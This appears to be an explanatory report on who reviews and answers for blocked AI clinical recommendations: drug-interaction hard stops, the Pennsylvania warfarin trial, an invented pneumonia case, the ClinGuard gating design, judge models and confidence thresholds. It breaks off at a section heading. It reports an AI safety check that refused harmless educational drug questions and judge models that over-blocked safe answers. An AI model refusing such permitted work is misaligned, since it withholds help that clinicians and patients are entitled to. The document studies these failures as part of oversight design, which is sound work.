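# Human review of blocked AI clinical recommendations: who decides and who is accountable

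## What a blocked recommendation is and how it reaches a clinician

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. Some of it proposes a diagnosis, test, drug or dose. Some of it checks proposals from a person or another program against the patient's record and a set of rules. If a proposal fails the check, the software may only warn, or it may block the recommendation until someone lets it through. A doctor or pharmacist usually has to judge whether the proposal or the objection is right for the patient.

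*International visualization analysis of research hotspots and development trends*, a 2025 literature survey, dates the first research on clinical decision support to the late 1950s and the first system to Stanford University in the mid-1970s. Decision support entered everyday hospital work with computerized order entry, in which a doctor types a drug order into the record system instead of writing it by hand. Strom and Schinnar (2011) explain in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* that software could then detect a wrong dose or a harmful drug combination as the doctor prescribed. In 2009 the US government put $34 billion into health information technology, with order entry as a key element. Decision support is now a required feature of government-certified record systems, according to *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education*, and most of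 it still consists of rules that display alerts.

A typical rule has an if-then form, such as "if the patient takes drug A and the order is for drug B, warn." *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator* describes the later progression from such rules to machine-learning models that predict conditions such as sepsis, and then to AI agents that coordinate several models and tools. A clinician can trace why a rule fired but, as *MDEF-AI* points out, often cannot trace why a model made a recommendation based on statistical patterns. Some of the newest designs therefore use a language model to propose a recommendation and fixed rules to check it.

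### How the decision comes to a person

In the oldest arrangement, software checks a clinician's own order. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes such a system at two hospitals in Riyadh. The software compares the patient's record, including current and past medicines, with a knowledge base of rules and produces an alert when a rule applies. Some rules came with the order-entry system, and the hospitals' clinical pharmacists adapted others to local practice. Seven of the eleven alert types in use contained local changes. The alert appears after the clinician has made a decision and prompts them to reconsider it.

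Clinicians are in a different position when the software checks another AI system's proposal. The reviewer, the person who decides on a blocked recommendation, may have had no part in making it and sees the proposal and the objection together. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) presents a design from Duke University in which a language model drafts an action and separate software checks the draft before anything happens. The software checks permissions first, then whether each claim points to a source in the record and whether the action fits the hospital's policies, is complete and has a named human owner. Its verdict is approve, revise, veto or escalate. Escalation passes the decision to a person with more authority or expertise, here a clinician, a pharmacist or a patient navigator, and the system logs that person's choice. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorized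 clinician signs them.

The evidence for this design is still thin. Wu and colleagues built it for coordination work, such as finding a patient a place in a nursing facility, and have tested it only on stored and synthetic records. When they planted 500 faults in proposals based on real hospital records, the layer caught 87.4% of them. But no proposal in the tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked forms that the rules required. The tests therefore give little idea of how often such a layer would stop a proposal that deserved to go ahead.

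Sometimes an AI system withholds a recommendation because its confidence is too low, and leaves the case to a clinician. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, built such a system for children with epilepsy in Uganda, where specialists are scarce. It reads the clinic notes and proposes combinations from a list of ten drugs. The system runs several versions of its learned instructions and measures confidence by the weighted agreement among their proposals. Its precision was 95% when it handled only the half of cases in which it was most confident, and 99% when it handled only the most confident quarter. The remaining cases would go to a specialist. Precision here means agreement with the treating physician's prescription, which is a reasonable measure but cannot show that the prescription was the best one.

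Withholding a recommendation depends on the system's ability to tell when it is unsure. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that even highly accurate language models often answer medical multiple-choice questions when they should abstain. Giving models an explicit option to abstain helped much more than using a larger model. A withheld recommendation also affects the clinician who receives the case. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites work by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model.

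### Blocks, flags and overrides

A flag is a warning that lets the recommendation proceed, while a block stops it from taking effect unless someone lets it through. In practice, it matters most who can do this. The person who encounters a hard stop cannot override it, but the person who encounters a soft stop can, sometimes only after giving a reason. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* gives the example of a doctor who orders a spinal scan outside the guidelines. A hard stop prevents the order, while a soft stop allows it with an explanation. There is usually still a way past a hard stop, and *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* mentions calling a pharmacist or a medical specialist as a typical one.

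One alert can be both a hard stop and a soft stop. In 2006 two University of Pennsylvania hospitals began a trial of what Strom and Schinnar call a "nearly hard-stop" alert. It appeared when a clinician ordered warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic combination that makes bleeding on warfarin much more likely. The alert described the pair as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A clinician could get past it by telephoning the pharmacist, or by entering in the pop-up window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a fungal lung infection that mostly affects people with weakened immunity. Entering that reason needed nobody else's agreement, so the alert worked as a soft stop in those cases. Clinicians used this exception seven times during the trial.

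In research on drug alerts, "override" means going ahead despite a block or flag. In the EU's AI Act, it means going against the AI. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The two meanings conflict when a rule blocks an AI system's proposal, because a clinician who overrides the block is following the AI. A high override rate could then be a sign of independent judgment or of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. It is clearer to use "override" only for going ahead despite a block or flag, and to say that a clinician "rejects" an AI recommendation that nothing blocked.

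Even within drug-alert research, the number of overrides depends on the definition. The Pennsylvania trial treated an alert as successful if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a study of an emergency department in Seoul, counted an override if the physician entered the same prescription again within 48 hours. If a doctor cancelled an order and re-entered it an hour later, the Pennsylvania trial would have counted the alert as successful, while the Seoul study would have counted an override.

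### An invented case

This case is invented, but the medicine is real. A 61-year-old woman with a mechanical heart valve has taken warfarin for years to prevent clots. One evening she arrives at hospital with fever, worsening breathlessness and low blood oxygen. She tests positive for HIV, which she did not know she had, and her doctors strongly suspect Pneumocystis pneumonia. The hospital's AI prescribing assistant, a language model that reads the patient's record and drafts orders, proposes intravenous trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Before the draft can become an order, a drug-interaction rule blocks it because warfarin is on her medication list. The block is a hard stop, which means the ward doctor who would sign the order cannot override it. The software sends the case to the on-call pharmacist for review.

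The rule has good grounds. Vega, Smith and colleagues (2023) explain in *Warfarin and Antibiotics* that the antibiotic is thought to inhibit a liver enzyme that breaks down warfarin and to disturb gut bacteria that produce vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting. Most of the studies they collect found a twofold to fivefold increase in serious bleeding, depending on the patients and on what counted as bleeding. These figures are relative, so they do not give this woman's own chance of bleeding.

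The proposal also has good grounds. The US treatment guideline *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (2026) recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for 21 days as the preferred treatment at every level of severity, and advises doctors to start before the diagnosis is certain if suspicion is high. Alternatives include pentamidine and primaquine with clindamycin, but primaquine requires a blood test first to rule out an inherited enzyme deficiency. The Pennsylvania exception would not have helped her because it covered prevention of the infection and she needs treatment.

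The danger of upholding the block begins that evening, while the danger of lifting it builds over days and can be detected early with blood tests. In one study that Vega and colleagues report, the odds of hospital admission for gastrointestinal bleeding were about 1.5 times higher in the first five days after the antibiotic and about 2.5 times higher on days six to ten. For patients who need both drugs, Vega and colleagues favor a middle course of monitoring the INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, and considering a lower dose of warfarin. If her INR is in its target range and she is not bleeding, the block looks like a false block, meaning that the blocked recommendation was right for the patient. The rule would still be correct about the interaction, but it has no access to the reason for the order.

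### Who shaped the decision

Other people's decisions have already shaped the case by the time the pharmacist opens it. The model's developer decided which parts of the record the assistant reads and whether it mentions interactions when it proposes a drug. The rule's author decided that the two drug names alone trigger it, whatever the infection. That author is often outside the hospital. The hospital in Seoul, for example, bought its rules from a company that updates them weekly. The hospital is the deployer, the body that puts the AI system into use. It bought the assistant, made this rule a hard stop rather than a flag, and chose the on-call pharmacist as reviewer. The pharmacist upholds or lifts the block. The ward doctor, as prescriber, then decides whether to sign an order, and has to arrange the INR tests if both drugs go ahead.

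The pharmacist has decision authority over the block, meaning the power to decide whether to lift it. The ward doctor has decision authority over the order, because lifting the block does not prescribe anything. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and answer for it, and liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. These can fall on different parties. For example, the pharmacist may have to explain at a review meeting why she lifted the block, while the hospital pays any compensation, even though neither of them wrote the rule that triggered the block.

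Writers on the subject do not consistently distinguish these ideas. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) finds that the people involved interpret "accountability" in many ways. Health Education England, formerly the training body of England's health service, used the broader word "responsibility" and wrote that it could fall on the clinician, the deploying organization, the developer, or those who validated and approved the tool.

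The phrase "human in the loop" also fails to distinguish these roles. *Proposed Policy Positions*, a 2026 document from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), calls the concept "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and divides it into four loops: design, clinical use, governance, and learning after deployment. In the invented case, the pharmacist works only in the clinical loop. The choice of a hard stop belongs to governance, and she cannot change it that evening. AMIA concludes that a clinician's check of the output is not enough, given how little information a clinician has in a single encounter, and that oversight must include the organization. For example, the pharmacist can correct the rule's result for one patient, but the rule will fire in the same way for the next.

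### The four possible results

A block can be right or wrong for the patient, and the reviewer can uphold it or lift it. Lifting a block with conditions, such as extra INR tests, still counts as lifting it.

| | Reviewer upholds the block | Reviewer lifts the block |
|---|---|---|
| **Block right for the patient** | The patient avoids a dangerous drug and gets another treatment | The dangerous drug reaches the patient |
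| **Block wrong for the patient (false block)** | The patient gets the needed drug late, or not at all | The needed drug goes ahead after a delay |

Small changes to the facts can move the invented case to a different row of this table. With an INR in range and no bleeding, it belongs in the bottom row. If the woman had arrived with an INR far above target and blood in her stool, the block would probably be right, and the pharmacist should uphold it and suggest one of the alternatives. It is fair to judge the reviewer's decision by what they could have known at the time, because whether a patient later bleeds doesn't reliably show whether the decision to lift a block was sound.

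Park and colleagues sorted 382 real alerts in much this way. The alerts required no response, so the doctor who placed the order also decided whether to follow the warning. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records and found 13 correct warnings that doctors followed and 15 that doctors wrongly overrode. Another 340 warnings were wrong for the patient and doctors rightly overrode them, while 8 were wrong and doctors followed them. The panel could not judge the response in the other 6 cases. The sample came from alerts that doctors often overrode and left out drug-drug interactions, so these proportions are weak evidence about a warfarin rule. The panel members also agreed only weakly on whether a doctor's response had been appropriate, which suggests that placing a case in the table also requires clinical judgment.

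A false block that the reviewer upholds is the easiest result to miss, because the harm comes from care the patient did not receive. The Pennsylvania investigators found such cases because they looked for them every month. Four patients had gone without a drug they needed: two waited for warfarin, one waited three days for the antibiotic, and one critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic to prevent infection. The records showed no injury from the delays, but the ethics board judged the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. Penn Medicine reported that the hospitals then had a pharmacist call the prescriber whenever someone ordered both drugs.

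## Choosing what to block, what to flag and what to let through

The warfarin rule in the invented case checks only two drug names. The hospital could make the rule more precise, add a second model that reads the whole record, or have the prescribing assistant withhold its advice when its confidence is low. These options differ in how many dangerous recommendations they let through and how many good ones they hold up.

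### Fixed rules

A fixed rule can use a patient's other drugs, allergies, age, diagnoses or laboratory results. It always gives the same answer for the same data, so a hospital can test it before using it. But someone has to keep revising the rules, and *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* notes that the rules still often miss problems that arise from several factors together.

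Most US hospitals buy their drug rules from a commercial supplier and decide which ones to switch on. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much those decisions matter for one rule set, Medi-Span. It used a standard test in which testers enter unsafe orders for fictitious patients and count how many produce a warning. With every rule switched on, Medi-Span scored 94%. Hospitals that used it averaged 65.7% in 2018, with individual scores from 24.2% to 100%. For orders that could kill a patient, the full rule set scored 100% and the hospitals averaged 81.2%.

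The hospitals did well on allergies (96.6%) but badly where the rule depended on more information about the patient. They warned about only 36.1% of drugs that were unsafe for the patient's diagnosis and 22% of those unsafe for the patient's age. The brand of record system explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores, and Co and colleagues conclude that each hospital's own settings matter far more. Two of them work for the company that sells Medi-Span, but the range among hospitals is too wide for that to be a serious concern. An important gap in the score is that it doesn't count warnings about safe orders, which may be why hospitals switched rules off.

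Extending a rule to more situations can also do damage. *MDIA* (2026) describes a group of language models with a check for drugs that are unsafe for the patient's condition. For example, if a user asks for a translated leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhea with a fever, which is unsafe, the check either refuses the request or inserts a warning. The developers first applied this check only to writing tasks. When they extended it to every task, the system's score on a medical benchmark fell by 13.8 percentage points in a 50-case sample, because it refused harmless educational questions that mentioned a drug.

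Simple word matching has a similar weakness. *Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) assigns wound patients to a risk level by keyword: "necrotizing" means critical risk, "pus" high risk and "incision" medium risk. If an answer contains a banned phrase, a separate filter replaces the answer with a safety alert. A plain keyword match can't distinguish "pus" from "no pus," so it is a better basis for a flag than for a block.

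Machine learning can make a check more selective. Sheba Medical Center in Israel used MedAware, a program that looks for preventable medication risks. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, it produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules, and the alerts were five times more clinically relevant. In a separate study at two Boston medical centers, 79.7% of a reviewed sample of MedAware's alerts were clinically valid. These figures cover only the alerts MedAware raised, so they don't measure how many dangerous prescriptions it let through. The existing rules in Boston would have missed 68.2% of the alerts MedAware raised, which supports adding such a check to the rules but not removing the rules.

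### A second model as judge

A language model can also judge another model's proposal. The judging model receives the case, the proposal and written criteria, and returns a verdict or score. Unlike the warfarin rule, it can read the reason for an order in the notes. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a system for patients' questions that gives each draft answer two risk scores and releases it only if neither exceeds a set limit. Otherwise, the system revises the draft and scores it again. Its criteria count naming a drug and dose as a violation, which may be sensible for patients but would make a prescribing assistant useless.

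A separate check can catch errors that a model makes despite having the right information. In tests reported in *Trust but Verify* (2026), leading commercial models recommended withdrawn drugs even after their own searches had found the withdrawal. The paper proposes an auditor that looks for banned drugs and sends the recommendation back for a different choice.

The judge can also be wrong. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to find answers that gave a firm diagnosis or treatment on insufficient evidence. In a sample that physicians also rated, the judge marked 44% of answers as unsafe, while the physicians, by majority vote, marked 6.7%. Only about 15% of the judge's warnings were right. In another sample, it caught all six answers that most of the physicians considered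 unsafe, but it passed only 55% of the safe ones. Six cases are too few to show that it rarely misses unsafe answers.

When Claude Sonnet 5 judged 3,534 of the same answers, it agreed with GPT-5.4-nano on only 67% of them. GPT-5.4-nano alone rated 1,147 answers unsafe, and Sonnet alone rated 15 unsafe. The physicians agreed with Sonnet on all 46 disputed answers that they could judge.

Other judges are too lenient. In a 50-answer sample, all four judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) approved more answers than the stricter clinician did. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between judges and experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely by task, scoring criteria and model. A hospital should therefore test a judge on its own cases before letting it block recommendations.

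The choice of judge also matters when models correct each other's work. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists. Adding a second model improved the advice only if a strong model did the final review. Teams of models from different companies did better than models from one company reviewing their own work, probably because their mistakes overlapped less.

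In the same study, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Software that examines only what a proposal contains cannot catch them. It also needs a list of what the proposal should contain.

### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold makes an AI system withhold any recommendation whose confidence is below a set number. The idea goes back to what *Answer or Defer?* (2026) calls Chow's reject option, which formalized the trade-off between making errors and leaving cases unanswered. A higher threshold withholds more wrong recommendations but also more right ones. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) measures one side of this trade-off, the share of a model's errors that fall below each possible threshold.

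Withholding low-confidence answers works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *Answer or Defer?* cites audits of AI systems reading brain scans, which found average stated confidence of 0.82 to 0.97 on wrong answers. A threshold of 0.8 would probably have let many of these wrong answers through. Confidence can also be accurate on average but wrong for particular diseases, and *OmniMed-Jev* cites evidence that withholding answers then harms patients with under-represented conditions.

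Disagreement among several models is an alternative to stated confidence. Qin, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation*, train five networks separately, and each estimates the long-term benefit of every possible treatment. For each treatment, the system divides the standard deviation of the five estimates, σ, by the absolute value of their mean, μ. It then takes the largest ratio and compresses it to a number between 0 and 1:

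u = tanh(max σ/|μ|)

A case goes to an expert if u is above 0.2, which means the estimates for at least one treatment have a standard deviation of more than about 20% of their mean. Fixed rules for vital signs and contraindications also block treatments, whatever the value of u.

The threshold sent 13.1% of simulated cases and 39.9% of ovarian cancer cases to an expert. Qin and colleagues attribute the higher rate to real clinical uncertainty. The formula may also contribute, because it uses the largest disagreement over any treatment, and the cancer data had 47 treatment combinations while the simulation had five. The experiment used a model in place of the expert, so it can't show whether a person would have improved the outcome.

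When confidence is low, it sometimes makes sense to ask for more information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) separates asking for a missing fact about the patient from handing the case to a clinician. In the warfarin case, if the INR is missing, a blood test should come first, since a pharmacist can add little until the result arrives.

A hospital can also instruct a model to avoid a firm answer when the evidence is insufficient. Afrasyab gave four models this instruction and told them to list the missing evidence. Unsafe answers became less common, but on cases with complete information the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. The drop was 2 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model scored these diagnoses and no clinician checked the scores, so the exact figures are provisional. Still, a hospital that changes its model should not assume the old instruction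 or threshold will work the same way.

Withholding predictions also changes clinicians' decisions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The analysis covered predictions that the system had marked as potentially harmful, nearly all of them wrong. Clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the predictions, and 55% when the system instead displayed "the model defers to you."

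Withholding the AI's advice was better than showing bad advice, but clinicians then failed to give 42% of the needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI. Some may have taken the missing advice as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. A hospital that sets a threshold should therefore check what happens to patients when advice is withheld, as well as the accuracy of the advice that is shown.

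### How ClinGuard combines the checks

ClinGuard, the Duke University system for coordinating care, puts a language model's proposal through five gates in order:

1. Does the software have permission to use this information and take this action?
2. Does every claim point to a source in the record?
3. Have the required earlier steps taken place, and does any policy forbid the action?
4. Is the action complete and consistent?
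5. How risky is it, which named person owns it, and who must sign?

The sequence stops at the first failure. For example, if the language model drafts a referral to a nursing facility without a required screening form, the third gate returns "revise" with an instruction to attach the form and run the check again. This option is useful because some faults need a correction, not a clinician's judgment. A forbidden action gets a "veto" and goes to a person. Cases that the software cannot resolve get "escalate." Only a proposal that passes all five gates gets "approve."

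Most of the gates use fixed rules on recorded data. One rule defines unstable circulation as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes, current use of a drug to raise blood pressure, or a blood lactate of at least 4 mmol/L. If the data are missing, another component can infer the answer from the notes and attach a confidence score. If the score is below 0.9, ClinGuard treats the answer as unknown, and an unknown answer can never lead to approval.

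The 0.9 threshold is a starting value that depends on risk. Wu and colleagues at Duke expect 0.95 or above for urgent or irreversible actions and a lower value for low-risk administrative drafts. High-risk cases also go to a more qualified reviewer. For low-risk cases, revision is preferred to blocking. To set a threshold, a hospital would first run ClinGuard without letting it act, on at least a few hundred cases in each unit and workflow. Clinicians who did not write the rules would then judge a sample, concentrating on cases near the threshold. Nobody has yet done this with a hospital's own data.

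Before a rule can block anything, it must pass tests on cases where it should fire, cases where it should not, and cases where it should give no answer. The warfarin rule would have benefited from such tests. A patient with an INR far above target should trigger the hard stop. The woman in the invented case, who had a safe INR and urgently needed the antibiotic, should not. If the INR is missing, the rule should return "unable to determine".

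Wu and colleagues tested the gates by planting five types of fault in stored proposals: a missing requirement, an invented policy number, a skipped step, out-of-date patient information, and unfinished work reported as complete. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 altered synthetic cases and 87.4% of altered hospital records. It caught at least 99% of every type except missing requirements, where it caught 56.5% in the synthetic cases and 37.0% in the hospital records. Those low rates are little evidence about the check itself, because a catch counted only if the check fired on the altered case and not on the original, and the originals already lacked a required form. The high rates are not strong evidence either, because the faults came from the gates' own specifications and real mistakes may look different.

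The lack of approvals is more worrying, because ClinGuard vetoed or escalated even the 674 proposals without planted faults. Only 20.5% of these contained a violation serious enough for a hard block. ClinGuard tried to revise some of them first, averaging 2.5 rounds each. A hospital using the system in this state would have to review everything by hand.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even an accurate check produces many false blocks if harmful recommendations are rare. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 (1%) are harmful and 9,900 are harmless. A check with 90% sensitivity blocks 90 of the harmful ones and misses 10. If its specificity is 95%, it also blocks 5% of the harmless ones, or 495. The reviewer therefore receives 585 blocked recommendations, of which only 90, or about 15%, are harmful.

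The table adds two variations, with sensitivity still at 90% and three minutes for each review.

| Harmful recommendations | Specificity | Harmful ones blocked | Harmless ones blocked | Blocks that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 29 hours |
| 1% | 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 9.5 hours |
| 5% | 95% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 46 hours |

If sensitivity stays the same, raising specificity from 95% to 99% cuts review time by two thirds. In practice, sensitivity usually falls, because a stricter condition for blocking lets more harmful recommendations through. Low specificity makes the review load unmanageable. A judge that caught every harmful recommendation but passed only 55% of harmless ones, like GPT-5.4-nano in Afrasyab's study, would block 4,555 recommendations in the 1% case. About 2% of those blocks would be correct, and reviewing them all would take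 228 hours.

Real systems can come close to the first row. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* cites a study by Zwietering and colleagues in which a rule-based system made an average of 4.8 remarks per patient, 85% of which required no action.

The 1% figure is an assumption, and each hospital needs its own figure. In *First, do NOHARM*, AI advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. If at most a fifth of those cases involved a harmful action rather than an omission, a check on proposed actions could catch severe harm in roughly 0.6% to 5% of cases. This estimate is crude because the cases were difficult specialist questions and each can contain many recommendations. Routine prescribing could be much safer.

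### When review is worth its cost

A check can fail by letting harm through or by creating needless work. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) rates medical advice on both, as "harm" and "overburden," and finds that physicians score low on each. A hospital has to measure both on the same scale to decide whether to block a recommendation or let it through.

Suppose a check has picked out a group of recommendations. Let p be the chance that one of them is harmful and H the size of the harm. If the hospital lets them all through, the expected harm for each is p·H. If it blocks them for review, the reviewer stops a harmful one with chance q, which leaves an expected harm of p·(1−q)·H. Each review costs c, and a harmless recommendation also suffers a needless delay that costs d. Review is worth its cost when the harm it prevents exceeds what it adds:

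p·q·H > c + (1−p)·d

H, c and d must be in the same unit. With p = 0.05, H = 100, c = 1 and d = 1, the left side is 5q and the right side is 1.95. Review is worthwhile only if q exceeds 0.39, so the reviewer has to stop about four in ten harmful recommendations.

The value of p must be calculated from the recommendations under review. If the hospital in the first row of the table reviewed all 10,000, p would be 0.01 and q would have to exceed 1.99, which is impossible. If it reviews only the 585 that the check picks out, p is about 0.15 and q needs to exceed only 0.12. At these costs, the check makes human review worthwhile because harmful recommendations are more common among those it picks out.

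A longer delay can reverse the answer. If d rises to 5 in the example with p = 0.05, the right side becomes 5.75, and even a perfect reviewer is not worth the wait. The woman with pneumonia may be in this position. The hospital could give the first dose of the antibiotic and have the pharmacist review the order before the bleeding risk builds up over the following days. It could also use a flag, which makes d close to zero. Then q is the chance that the prescriber heeds a correct warning, and c is the time spent reading it. If both a block and a flag pass the test, the one with the larger gap between the two sides is better. If neither passes, the recommendation should go through without a warning.

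The formula's biggest omission is that the reviewer may uphold a false block. The patient may then never get the treatment, but d covers only delay. A fuller version adds (1−p)·r·L to the right side, where r is the chance of this mistake and L is the harm from losing the treatment. If r is 0.1 and L is 20 in the original example, the reviewer must stop 77% of harmful recommendations instead of 39%.

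The formula also treats q and c as fixed, although a reviewer who sees hundreds of false blocks may become less careful, and a long queue makes every patient wait. It counts harm that a ward doctor or nurse would have caught anyway as prevented by the check, so H should be lower where other safeguards exist. A correct block can also delay care, because the patient still needs some other treatment. A threshold that does more good than harm on average across the hospital may still repeatedly delay treatment for patients with a rare disease.

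## Deciding who may lift a block

The choice of reviewer affects how many dangerous recommendations get through, how many patients lose a treatment they need, and how long the decision takes. A hospital can authorize the treating clinician, a pharmacist, a second clinician, or a senior or specialist to lift a block, or it can allow no one to. Most hospitals will need more than one arrangement, because a reviewer who suits a routine interaction may be too slow for an emergency.

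### The treating clinician

The quickest arrangement lets the treating clinician lift the block alone. They have usually examined the patient and know why the drug was proposed, and the hospital needs no extra staff. The main weakness is that nobody else checks the decision. Pharmacy Times' *Warfarin prescribed despite potentially serious interactions with other medications* reports that Swedish doctors regularly prescribed sulfamethoxazole, part of the antibiotic combination in the warfarin case, to patients on warfarin, although about 80% of doctors in Sweden used software that listed the interaction. Some of those patients may have needed both drugs, so the data don't show how many prescriptions were mistakes.

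A hospital can require a password to make lifting a block more deliberate. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied such a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. A password can identify who lifted a block, but it doesn't provide a second opinion.

Asking for a written reason takes a little longer and gives other staff something to check, but it doesn't seem to change many decisions. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 studies of drug alerts and found no sign that requiring a reason made prescribers more likely to change an order. They also cite a study by Slight and colleagues, which found evidence of monitoring in the records for only 36% of cases where prescribers had overridden an alert by saying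 they would monitor the patient.

That is a serious problem for warfarin, because "will monitor INR" is the obvious reason to give. The software could require the clinician to order the first INR test before it releases the antibiotic.

A reason is also more useful if someone can check it against the record. For example, patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can kill them, but some cancer treatments require daily doses. In its 2024–2025 best practices for hospitals, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US nonprofit, therefore recommends a hard stop on every order for daily oral methotrexate until someone verifies a suitable cancer diagnosis.

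### The warfarin trial

The Pennsylvania trial tested what happens when lifting a block takes effort. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues randomly assigned 985 clinicians to the nearly hard-stop alert and 986 to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber to warn of bleeding. Nearly all of the clinicians were doctors in training. A pharmacist could be involved in either group, but with the block the prescriber usually had to phone the pharmacist.

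The university's ethics board was so confident in the block that, before approving the trial, it questioned whether withholding the block from the control group was ethical.

Clinicians placed 8,826 orders for one drug or the other during the trial. The block appeared 194 times and would have appeared 148 times in the control group. Clinicians in the block group did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57.2% of cases, compared with 13.5% in the control group. After adjustment for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person, the block cut the odds of reordering by 88%. The response was best in the first three months and then steadily worsened, although the groups still differed at the end.

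The ten-minute limit probably exaggerates the advantage of the block. A pharmacist could easily call later than that, and the trial would not have counted an order cancelled after such a call as a success. The 194 alerts also involved only 55 clinicians treating 52 patients, so many of these clinicians must have encountered the block several times.

The four patients with treatment delays made up about one in 13 of these 52. The two warfarin delays lasted one day and three days. The ethics board stopped the trial in February 2007, after six of the planned seven months, so little data was lost. More importantly, the investigators did not establish how many patients bled because they received both drugs, so Strom and Schinnar could not determine whether the block did more good than harm.

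After the trial, about 300 patients a year at the hospitals still received both drugs, according to Penn Medicine, sometimes for good reasons such as treating HIV. The delays point to a flaw in the block's design, since nobody reviewed a case unless the prescriber phoned the pharmacist. Software that sends every blocked case straight to a reviewer, as in the invented case, avoids this problem.

### Later reviews of hard stops

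Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 articles on hard stops in 2018. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that 11 of the 15 studies that measured how care was delivered found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Hard stops did better than soft stops in three of four direct comparisons. None of those comparisons measured adverse events, the information a hospital most needs when choosing between the two.

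Clinicians also found ways around hard stops. In one study, they avoided a note template because it forced them to record the purpose of chemotherapy. In another, the investigators suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold for a block. Hard stops were more acceptable where users helped design them and the hospital responded quickly to complaints. *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds in the acute* (ISMP, 2023) recommends that physicians and pharmacists take part in decisions about hard stops.

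Many studies have examined drug alerts in general, but the evidence is weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) covers 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing. The benefit appeared in 50 of the 56 non-randomized studies but only 8 of the 13 randomized trials, which suggests that weaker designs made alerts look better than they were. Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes.

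The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has a similar concern about studies of medication-related decision support. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* finds moderate evidence that such software reduces medication errors and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries. Evidence on benefits and harms usually comes from different studies in different settings, so the net effect is hard to estimate. The Pennsylvania trial is valuable because it looked for both in the same setting, though it did not measure bleeding.

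### A pharmacist

Pharmacists know the drugs well and usually have no stake in the original proposal, and there is some evidence that prescribers listen to them. Hussain and colleagues compared 15 studies of pop-up alerts that interrupted prescribers with 7 studies of other arrangements, four of which sent the alerts to pharmacists. Prescribers changed their orders in response to 38.7% of the pop-ups and 61.6% of the alerts in the other seven studies. The pharmacist studies mostly concerned antibiotics and doses for patients with poor kidney function.

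Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists filter out irrelevant warnings and deliver the rest more politely than a pop-up. The comparison covers different hospitals, drugs and alerts, so it can't isolate the effect of the pharmacist. It also measures whether prescribers followed the advice, some of which may have been wrong. Hussain and colleagues excluded hard stops, so their figures are only indirect evidence about lifting blocks. Still, sending routine drug-interaction alerts to a pharmacist seems a better starting point than adding another pop-up.

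Pharmacist review takes staff time, especially at night. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital where pharmacists did not check prescriptions after a certain hour. In a survey, the hospital's physicians ranked the alert about this deadline as the most problematic. A hospital that names a pharmacist as reviewer therefore has to pay for pharmacist cover whenever the software can block an order, or name someone else for the remaining hours. A pharmacist working by phone may also know too little about the patient's condition, and needs a quick way to reach the ward doctor.

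### A second clinician, a senior or nobody

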